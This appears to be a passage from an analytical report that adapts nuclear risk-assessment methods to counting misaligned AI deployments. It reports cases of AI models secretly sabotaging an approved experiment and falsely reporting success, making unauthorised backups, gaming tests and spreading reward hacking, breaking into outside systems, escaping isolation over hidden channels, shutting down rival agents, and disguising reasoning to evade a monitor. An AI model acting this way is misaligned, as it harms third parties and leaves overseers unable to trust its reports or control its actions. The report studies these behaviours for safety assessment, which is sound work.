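Early nuclear PRAs mostly assumed a reactor at full power. A shut-down reactor may be less safe than it seems. It produces only residual heat and gives operators more time to respond, but workers may have taken backup equipment apart for maintenance, the containment may be open, and the cooling circuit may hold less water than usual.

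In March 1990 a truck at the Vogtle plant in Georgia hit a support for a power line while one of the reactors was shut down with a low water level. One emergency generator was out for maintenance, and the other started but then stopped. The reactor lost its cooling, and its water warmed by about 26 °C (46 °F) in the 36 minutes before operators restored power. Nobody was hurt. A study that covered the plant only at full power would not have included this accident.

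Analysts therefore assess low-power and shutdown conditions separately. They divide the year into operating states, according to such things as the water level, the temperature and which equipment is available. Each state gets its own initiating events and event trees. If *r*₁ is the hourly rate of core damage in the first state and *t*₁ is the number of hours per year that the plant spends in it, then:

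CDF = *r*₁*t*₁ + *r*₂*t*₂ + …

Suppose a plant spends 60 hours a year with a low water level, at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the other 8,700 hours at 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The low-water state contributes 6 × 10⁻⁶ and the rest of the year about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, so less than 1% of the time accounts for nearly a fifth of the total.

Each stage before a model's release has its own users, permissions and safeguards, and a short stage with weak safeguards could contribute a lot of the risk. Assessing only public releases would miss that risk, much as assessing a reactor only at full power would miss the risk from its other operating states.

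A reactor is in one operating state at a time, so its core can be damaged in only one state on a given occasion. A misaligned model, however, can be in several stages on the same day, and it usually carries the same flaw from one stage to the next. Adding up the misaligned models at every stage would therefore count some of them six or seven times.

### A count for each stage

Analysts can avoid double counting by listing each misaligned model once, under the furthest stage it reached. The invented figures below continue the earlier example, in which five developers release 20 models in a year, two of them misaligned. Models are assumed to go through the stages in order.

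| Furthest stage reached | Misaligned models | *F* if the count starts here | Chance of catastrophe for each | Catastrophes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with tools | 270 | 300 | 10⁻⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Evaluation | 20 | 30 | 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Contractor feedback | 3 | 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Staff pilot | 2 | 7 | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Routine internal work | 2 | 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
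| Selected outside testers | 1 | 3 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Public release | 2 | 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |

Models that never got past training make up 90% of the list but less than 4% of the risk. Counting from routine internal work gives an *F* of 5 and covers about 91% of the risk, while counting from public release gives an *F* of 2 and covers only about half.

These shares depend heavily on the invented chances of catastrophe. If the chance for a model that never got past training were 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁸, such models would account for 78% of the risk. The break-ins of 2026 are a reason to doubt that training and testing are as harmless as the table assumes, so analysts should keep the early rows in the table even if they leave them out of *F*.

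It seems best to start the count at routine internal work, but that needs a start date. Kwon and Casper warn that there may not be one, because staff can gradually move from trying a model out to relying on it. A workable rule might be to use the first day the company keeps the model's work, for instance by adding its code to a product or training another model on its data. Software companies usually log such changes. Model 2 would qualify, but not an experiment that researchers ran for a week and deleted. Some staff pilots would also qualify, which seems right if their results end up in the product.

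The exposure unit would also have to change, from releases to models used internally. If the five developers used 30 models internally and released 20 of them, the frequency would be 5 in 30, or about 0.17 per model used internally, compared with 0.1 per release.

Getting these numbers would be difficult. Misaligned deployment is appealing as a surrogate partly because people might be able to observe it, but outsiders can't observe internal use. Customers and independent researchers never see the model, and the summaries that California requires are confidential and don't include the underlying test results. In the example, anyone could check the list of 20 releases, but they would have to take the developers' word for the other ten models.

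## What if a model becomes misaligned after release?

Versions of an aligned model can become misaligned after release, when customers fine-tune them on their own data, give them memories that grow with use or connect them to other agents. If analysts assess each model only once, when it is first deployed, they will miss any misalignment that arises later and underestimate *F*, the yearly number of misaligned deployments.

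Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, so a fine-tuned model is a new model in a fairly literal sense. Memory, long conversations and other agents change only the input. An agent that goes wrong late in a long session is therefore still the original model, in a situation its testers may never have tried.

### Fine-tuning on flawed data

Jan Betley and colleagues published the original experiments on emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards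 for their interesting answers, but only 6% of the time to 48 questions fixed in advance. Models trained on secure code did not show this effect, so the flaws seem to have caused it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance instead of insecure code. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so someone skimming the data may miss the dangerous examples. In the team's tests, training on about 200 harmless examples reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code, though such repairs can leave hidden triggers behind.

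The effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters (weights). Misalignment appeared late in training, after the model had mostly learned the task. In five of the seven training runs that produced it, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. To do this, however, a customer would have to save intermediate versions and test them for misalignment. The most capable models are also probably above the size at which the effect became consistent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared four larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5, and found that fine-tuning on insecure code made all four less aligned.

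Few customers would train a model entirely on bad examples, so a mostly clean dataset with some errors is a more realistic danger. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested this in a February 2026 risk-analysis report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026). The researchers mixed flawed medical answers into ordinary training data and fine-tuned four open models. To measure dishonesty, they compared what each model said under pressure with what it said when asked neutrally. With only 1% flawed answers, the dishonesty rate rose above the original model's by about 30 percentage points for Qwen3-235B and about 24 for Seed-OSS-36B. The comparison is with the model before any fine-tuning, so part of the rise may come from fine-tuning itself.

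This seems to conflict with Dubiński and colleagues' finding that mixing in harmless data nearly eliminated misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But they tested for malice and extreme views, whereas Liu and colleagues measured whether a model would contradict its own beliefs under pressure, and such contradictions are probably easier to cause.

A model may become misaligned without bad data. Liu and colleagues also trained models on conversations rated highly by simulated users with biased preferences. These models became more dishonest than models trained on ratings from normal users. A company that regularly retrains its assistant on popular conversations could accidentally make it more dishonest.

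### Predicting the effect from the data

If people could predict which datasets cause misalignment, they could assess a fine-tuned model before anyone creates it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions to measure how accurate such predictions are. Each question specifies one of 17 models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 failures, such as sycophancy or deception. The forecaster gives a probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make that failure significantly more common.

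When simply asked, frontier models were poor at predicting whether the failure would emerge. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the failure emerged gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't.

The researchers' own system scored 0.80. An AI auditor reads the dataset and rates how coherently it pushes a model towards the failure in question and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often the failure emerged in other training runs and how often the model showed it beforehand. The researchers fitted the formula on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones with new datasets, which is roughly the situation a developer would face.

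Its probabilities were also fairly accurate. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). About 22% of the test cases were positive, so always forecasting 22% would score 0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.17. The system scored 0.134, about a fifth better. However, the outcomes came from multiple-choice questions, and every dataset was small. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from real training data, the resulting models did better on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

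Anyone making such a forecast has to consider the whole dataset. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show that poisoned data can have little effect alone but a much larger one when clean data is added. They told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy trained on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

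Their explanation is that training on the poisoned lists alone cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of the task, and tends to link the hidden trait to the task. The clean lists involve the same task without the trait, so adding them leaves only the name to link the trait to.

Misalignment can behave the same way. One poisoned dataset contained examples of an assistant gaming its grading criteria under an instruction to care only about passing. A model trained on this data alone gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about the same as a model that wasn't trained on it. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate under that instruction rose to 15.7%, but the rate under a normal instruction didn't change. These are small models, but the result is a problem for anyone who screens datasets one at a time, because a customer could create a misaligned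 model by combining two suppliers' datasets that each passed a test.

### Memory, feedback and long sessions

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. It usually develops in training, but a model can also do it after deployment, when it keeps adjusting its work to flawed feedback. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, a University of California, Berkeley dissertation, calls this in-context reward hacking and attributes it to the feedback loops that deployment creates. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a self-improving system whose measured pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% after an edit with no real content.

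Giving agents more time doesn't reliably help. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents one set of tests and hid a second set. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but fewer of the hidden ones, and in several settings this gap grew as the agents kept refining their code. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking. That seems too strong, because an agent that wasn't gaming the tests but failed to make the parts of a program work together would also produce a gap.

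Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) provide cleaner evidence in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of earlier games and the solution hidden in a file the models could find. Three of the five models tested opened the file, often only after several games, and a model that had opened it once almost always did so again. A one-game test would often have missed this.

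Long-term memory can have a larger effect. Liu and colleagues gave 11 models records of past interactions that had earned good feedback, and checked whether their next response was safe. Averaging their results over the models gives:

| Field | Unsafe responses without the memory | With the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% |

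In one typical shortcut, a model offered refunds that nobody had authorised, because refunds had pleased customers before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any field, with or without the memory. Reminding the models about safety usually helped only a little. The researchers designed all 40 cases, so the table shows how strongly memory can affect a model, but not how often real memories would do so.

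Drift in long conversations is common but harder to interpret. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, took copies of real coding sessions at various points and asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. On a scale from 0 to 3, the sessions moved 17 of 23 models at least 0.3 points further from their usual assistant manner than meaningless text of the same length did. The shift was often present at the first measurement and didn't build up steadily, and one short reminder usually reversed it. But a change in tone, such as saying it likes Python, hardly makes a model misaligned. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes more worrying cases, in which the content of a conversation gradually led a model to reinforce delusions or encourage suicidal thoughts, although AI models or researchers played the users.

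A model can also pick up another model's drift away from its goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents in a stock-trading simulation to maximise profit, then sent them messages urging them to cut emissions instead. The newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after its 30 steps and were given its history, several continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. So if a company replaces a weak model with a better one during a long task, the better model may not behave as it did in its tests.

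### Scaffolds and groups of agents

Changing a model's scaffold can make its behaviour better or worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote its own scaffold to get better grades. On a separate set of 38 programming problems, its rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for that. Release tests of the underlying model would not have predicted either rate.

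Other agents are part of a model's surroundings too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

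One accepted cheat had most of the effect, as these results for three OpenAI models show:

| Model | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traces the difference to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents that got this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents that had an empty record and didn't get the sentence.

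Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether a cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when the cheat was marked as accepted.

Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

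How often cheating carried over to the next problem depended on what agents could still see. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only written notes, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem. Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and every task had the same kind of flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Susceptibility to this kind of influence therefore varies a great deal between models, so developers could test for it before release.

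### What counts as a new deployment?

Suppose a model is used in a billion sessions a year and one in 100,000 goes badly wrong. If each bad session counted as a misaligned deployment, sessions alone would add 10,000 to *F*, which would then mostly measure how much the model is used. Each session also ends, and the next one usually starts afresh. It makes more sense to treat bad sessions as evidence about the model already in use.

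Much of what looks like a change after release was already true of the model at release. The weights of gpt-5.6-luna were the same before and after it saw that a teammate had cheated. Assessors who test a model under a list of conditions could include a long session, a memory full of rewarded shortcuts, and a team record with an accepted cheat. A model that cheats 96% of the time under one of these conditions would fail any sensible limit, if assessors count this sort of cheating as misalignment.

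A fine-tuned version is different because somebody made a lasting change to the model and deployed the result. It seems best to count it as a new deployment, but as a misaligned one only if it exceeds the limit and its parent did not. Otherwise a single misaligned model with 1,000 fine-tuned versions would add 1,001 to *F* because of one flaw. Assessors could check this by running the same tests on both models, much as Chen and colleagues compare each fine-tuned model with the original.

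Agent systems fall in between. A new scaffold around an unchanged model could count as a new version if many people use it and it makes the model exceed the limit. The same could apply to an agent whose memory has grown for a year and now affects everything it does. A company would need dated copies of the memory to tell when the agent crossed the limit, and many companies probably don't keep them.

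### Who is responsible for a modified model?

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, normally the company that developed it. As a rough criterion, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat someone who modifies a model as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the most powerful class of models, a modifier who can't find out that figure can instead use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴). The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

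Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to this. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Schreiber and Goldstein use an estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o. If each of the 6,000 insecure coding examples had about 500 tokens, training on them once would take

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10⁶) = 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

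This is about 1/900,000 of the threshold, yet it was enough to make the model misaligned. Computing power may be a reasonable guide to who has created a substantially new model, but a very poor one to who has changed a model's alignment. A customer below the threshold can still have duties as the provider of an AI system built on the model, particularly for high-risk uses.

A count could attribute each event to whoever modified the model and record which model they started from. If one developer's models appeared often in these records, that would suggest they were unusually easy to misalign. A developer can screen the data and test the result when customers fine-tune through its own service, but not once people have downloaded the weights. Poisoned data makes attribution harder, because the person who planted it, the supplier of the clean data and the customer who combined the two datasets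 may never have met.

### A chance at release and a rate over time

A release brings a single chance of misalignment, while changes in service bring new chances for as long as people use the model. Write *q* for the chance that a model is misaligned when released, *N* for the number of modified versions in use, and *r* for the rate at which each one becomes misaligned per year. The expected number of misaligned deployments after *T* years is approximately

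*q* + *N* × *r* × *T*

Suppose *q* is 2%, and there are 1,000 modified versions, each with a rate of 0.1% a year. The release contributes 0.02 expected events once. The modified versions contribute 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 expected event every year, 50 times as much as the release in the first year. If better release tests halved *q*, the first-year total would fall only from 1.02 to 1.01.

If the versions are independent, there is about a 63% chance of at least one event in a year. If they all depend on the same popular dataset, there might be a 0.1% chance of 1,000 events at once, and in most years there would be none.

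Whether the modified versions add more risk than the original release depends on *P*, the chance that a misaligned deployment leads to catastrophe. In the first year, they add as much risk as the original if their *P* is one-fiftieth of the original's. *P* is probably far lower than that for a shop's customer-service bot, but it might not be for a version that a defence ministry has fine-tuned to refuse less often.

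To show that *r* is as low as 0.1%, analysts would need about 3,000 version-years without a single case, by the 3/*n* rule for clean tests. They could get this by following 1,000 versions for three years. Forecasts could narrow the search, but not by much yet. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, the system from Chen and colleagues was right about 70% of the time. If it made both kinds of error at the same rate and screened 1,000 versions, one of them misaligned, it would flag about 300 aligned versions and have a 30% chance of missing the misaligned one.

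### Assessing a plant as built and as operated

Nuclear plants also change after they open. Owners replace pumps, rewrite procedures and take equipment out of service, so US standards require a PRA to describe the plant as built and as operated. Owners of reactors licensed under the NRC's newer combined licences must upgrade their PRA at least every four years. All operators must assess the added risk before starting maintenance. For permanent changes, NRC guidance treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year as very small.

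AI companies could copy the practice of assessing each change by how much risk it adds. Before connecting a model to a new tool or retraining it on last month's conversations, a company would estimate how much the change would raise the chance that the model exceeds the limit, and repeat the tests if the increase were more than, say, 0.1 percentage points. Four years would be far too long between full reviews, since companies retire many models sooner than that.

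The Nuclear Regulatory Commission knows where every American power reactor is and who runs it, while nobody has a complete list of the modified versions of a downloadable model. The effects of a change to a plant are also easier to trace. An analyst who learns that a plant has a new pump can update the pump's failure rate in the fault tree and keep most of the rest. After someone fine-tunes a model on car-repair advice, any of its earlier test results might be out of date, including those that have nothing to do with cars.

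## Which real cases of 2025 and 2026 would have counted?

A definition of misaligned deployment is only useful if people can apply it to real models. Five well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this would be hard. To try it, an analyst needs one fixed rule for each choice:

- **Definition:** the model deceives the people overseeing it, sabotages their work, evades their controls or takes access they refused.
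- **Rate:** it misbehaves more than once in 1,000 uses under some condition that could arise in normal use.
- **Severity:** at a minimum, it gets around access controls and hides this.
- **Capability:** it could contribute to a catastrophe.
- **Stage:** its developer relies on it for routine work, or people outside the company already use it.

Only models are counted, and an incident matters only as evidence about the model involved. A released model can therefore count because of something it did in a test.

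### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried too hard to please people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. User feedback and internal signals made the problem clear by 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

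OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests and a small user trial, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called that decision wrong.

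OpenAI named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns but did not measure any harm. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out to identify harms from ChatGPT's sycophancy after a news article reported that a chatbot's answers had sent people "spiraling". Such harm would be hard to trace to a version that was in service for less than a week. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and one harmful reply for every 100,000 of them would have affected 5,000 people.

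This misalignment was pervasive, the kind that testing should reveal. It got through because nobody was testing for it.

### Blackmail and sabotage in simulations

In 2025, Lynch and colleagues tested models from several companies in artificial scenarios, and some of the models resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. In a follow-up in summer 2026, the researchers found new failures by adjusting the scenarios until models misbehaved. These failures also occurred only in simulations, so nobody was harmed.

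In one scenario, a fictional AI lab wants to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent running the experiment has objected, and the project lead has overruled it. In that role, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the experiment so it would do nothing, then reported success. It admitted this only when the lead asked directly.

The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs, 11 times covertly. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, by making an unauthorised backup. The other ten models did nothing covert in 200 runs, but each of them openly blocked or changed the experiment without permission at least twice.

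A single experiment could therefore add 12 models to the count, or two, or one if assessors excused the backup, or none if they rejected the scenario as too contrived. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. That difference is too small to show that suspicion caused the sabotage.

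In one run of another scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a fictional founder mislead his investors about a payment to himself. In a second run, it warned the investors after the founder had told it to take no further action. Oddly, the definition covers the warning more clearly than the help with fraud, because giving the warning meant defying the person in charge.

### The Claude break-ins

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In all four, the model was told that the test was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the model connected.

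The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of work. Anthropic describes the harm:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it realised they were real.
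- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic found the first three cases by searching old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a break-in of its own. It did not find the fourth until August.

In July the company considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness, and it regretted relying so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. During the incident, the original model wrote several times that its next step would work whether or not the systems were real.

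Other details make an honest mistake more plausible, especially for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. A panel might reasonably call Mythos 5 misaligned but disagree about Opus 4.7.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions the incident in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. That incident would not raise a count that already included Mythos 5.

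### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a larger break-in. Most of the agents involved were supposed to work alone and offline. From May 2026 they found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. In July they broke into Hugging Face, obtained limited private data and credentials, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

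An internal-only research model, which OpenAI calls IM1, did most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI's commercial GPT-5.6 family, also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. All of them were taking security tests with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have.

An OpenAI team noticed the messages and some of the internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not understand what these signs meant. A security alert led to the discovery on 19 July, 54 days after an agent first got online. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack three days earlier.

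It is hard to call this an honest mistake, because one agent wrote that it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope", and carried on, while some others refused to take part. The agents were mostly looking for answers to test tasks they could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 (22% of the test) made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the break-in.

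The model's training seems to matter as well as the situation. Anthropic tested eight production models in a simplified simulation of the incident, and none attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked it in 38% of runs.

### Mythos 5 agents that shut down their rivals

The smallest case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic had independent Mythos 5 agents working on maths problems. A fault in the scaffold put some of them in the same workspace, where they shared files and usage limits. Many of them shut down other agents' programs and tried to protect their own. Some wrongly guessed that a filter was scanning their reasoning for forbidden keywords and switched to a disguised vocabulary.

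Automated monitoring of internal traffic found this behaviour. Anthropic reports no harm beyond the workspace. It saw the behaviour only once, which makes it rarer than other problems that appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

Anthropic then created a similar conflict on purpose for *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about each other. They ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. Copies of every model tested began sabotaging their rivals. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Fights are very rare in Anthropic's traffic but routine when agents have clashing instructions.

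### The cases against the five choices

Each cell gives the result for one rule, ignoring the others:

| Case | Definition | Rate | Severity | Capability | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Not counted: flattery is not a listed act | Counted: its usual behaviour changed | Not counted: it evaded no controls | Not counted: far weaker than 2026 models | Counted: public release |
| Simulated sabotage (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Counted: it secretly undid approved research | Disputed: 11 of 20 runs, but in a contrived scenario | Counted: it hid the sabotage | Counted: frontier model | Counted: already released |
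| Claude break-ins | Disputed: honest mistake or biased reasoning | Disputed: rare in the original tests, common in a re-creation | Disputed: real victims, but no concealment | Counted: broke into real companies | Counted: Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 were released |
| Hugging Face | Counted: agents knew they might lack permission | Disputed: much rarer with product safeguards | Counted: they escaped isolation and used unapproved channels | Counted: broke into two companies' systems | Disputed: the main model was internal-only |
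| Rival agents | Disputed: they harmed other agents, but some tried to evade a supposed filter | Disputed: seen once in traffic, routine in a re-creation | Disputed: evasive, but little harm | Counted: same model as in the break-ins | Counted: used internally, then released |

None of the five cases passes every test without dispute. Four would pass if every dispute were resolved in favour of counting them. The fifth, the GPT-4o update, would fail however the disputes were resolved. It did breach the Model Spec, OpenAI's published standard, so it would count under a definition based on such standards.

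The rate rule causes the most disputes. In the Claude case, the three incidents from Anthropic's first search involved six runs out of roughly 141,000 transcripts, or about four in 100,000, which is far below the limit of one in 1,000. But when Anthropic re-created the situation in simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The other seven models tested did so in 12% to 39% of runs, so all eight would be far over the limit. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably inflated because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the models. It also says it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use.

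For the OpenAI models, the result also depends on whether assessors test the bare model or the product. OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions. A 100-fold reduction would bring a rate of 5% of test runs down to 0.05%, half the limit, but would bring a rate of 20% down only to 0.2%, twice the limit. OpenAI published the reduction but not the bare model's rate.

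### Which choices change the total most?

Counting models instead of cases makes the differences clearer. Under the loosest version of every rule, the five cases include at least 17 models: the GPT-4o update, the 12 models in the simulated lab, Mythos 5, Anthropic's internal research model, IM1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 also took part in the break-ins, but they are already counted among the 12. The next table applies one of the five rules at a time and leaves the others loose.

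| Rule applied | Models that still count | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1 to 17 | Whether only ordinary use counts, or any tested condition |
| Definition | 4 to 16 | Whether open interference is sabotage, and which break-ins were mistakes |
| Severity | 4 to 8 | Whether a break-in without concealment is serious |
| Stage | 15 to 17 | Whether staff relied on the two internal research models |
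| Capability | 16 | Only the GPT-4o update drops out |

The rate rule and the definition affect the count by far the most. One careful assessor could report one misaligned model and another could report 17 from the same evidence. If they agreed on the overall risk, their values of *P*, the average chance that a misaligned deployment leads to catastrophe, would have to differ by a factor of 17.

Much of this range comes from the simulated lab, which is the only reason ten of the 17 models are included. Without those ten, the starting total is seven, the rate rule leaves one to seven, and the definition leaves two to six. The stage rule matters a little more, because the two internal research models are now two of seven rather than two of 17.

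A written rule could easily settle some of these disputes in advance, such as whether openly overriding an instruction counts and whether assessors should test the bare model or the product. Separating honest mistakes from biased reasoning would be harder. Anthropic took several weeks to change its mind about the break-ins, and it used repeated experiments and tools for reading the model's internal activity that outside assessors would not normally have.

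### How close were these cases to catastrophe?

The break-in at Hugging Face probably came closest to counting. Many agents worked together against their instructions for weeks and gained control of systems inside a company that trains frontier models. Mowshowitz adds that the agents incidentally corrupted OpenAI's training pipeline, which could do as much damage as deliberately sabotaging safety research. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It was still a long way from a catastrophe, since the agents were after test answers and some objected to what the others were doing. Many already had the answer they needed and carried on because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them.

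The Claude break-ins were more limited. Each involved a single agent that stuck to its assigned exercise. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and its public models have filters that would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Worryingly, though, a monitor meant to catch catastrophic sabotage would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the situation as unreal. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

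The simulated sabotage most resembles the routes to catastrophe that Anthropic worries about, which include undermining safety research. But it happened in a fictional lab, so it is weak evidence of how often Gemini 3.1 Pro would do the same in a real one. The fight between Mythos 5 agents did almost no damage, though similar behaviour could matter more if agents controlled something important.

Under a rule based on the rate in ordinary use, only the GPT-4o update would clearly count, and it was probably the furthest from catastrophe. A rule that required public release would leave out IM1, the main model in the most serious case. A rule based on testing models under a list of difficult conditions does better, because it can catch Mythos 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but somebody has to think of the conditions first. Anthropic, for example, had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation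 with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Five cases are too few to estimate how strongly a case's counting is related to its danger, but the relationship doesn't look close.

### Cases nobody knows about

Known incidents are a selected sample. Users could notice the GPT-4o problem, but the other four cases became public because a company or a research team disclosed them. Most of the details come from the developers. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident independently, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still listed things that OpenAI had not disclosed.

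METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so it would exclude the simulated sabotage. METR can't rule out that companies missed or did not report much more severe incidents.

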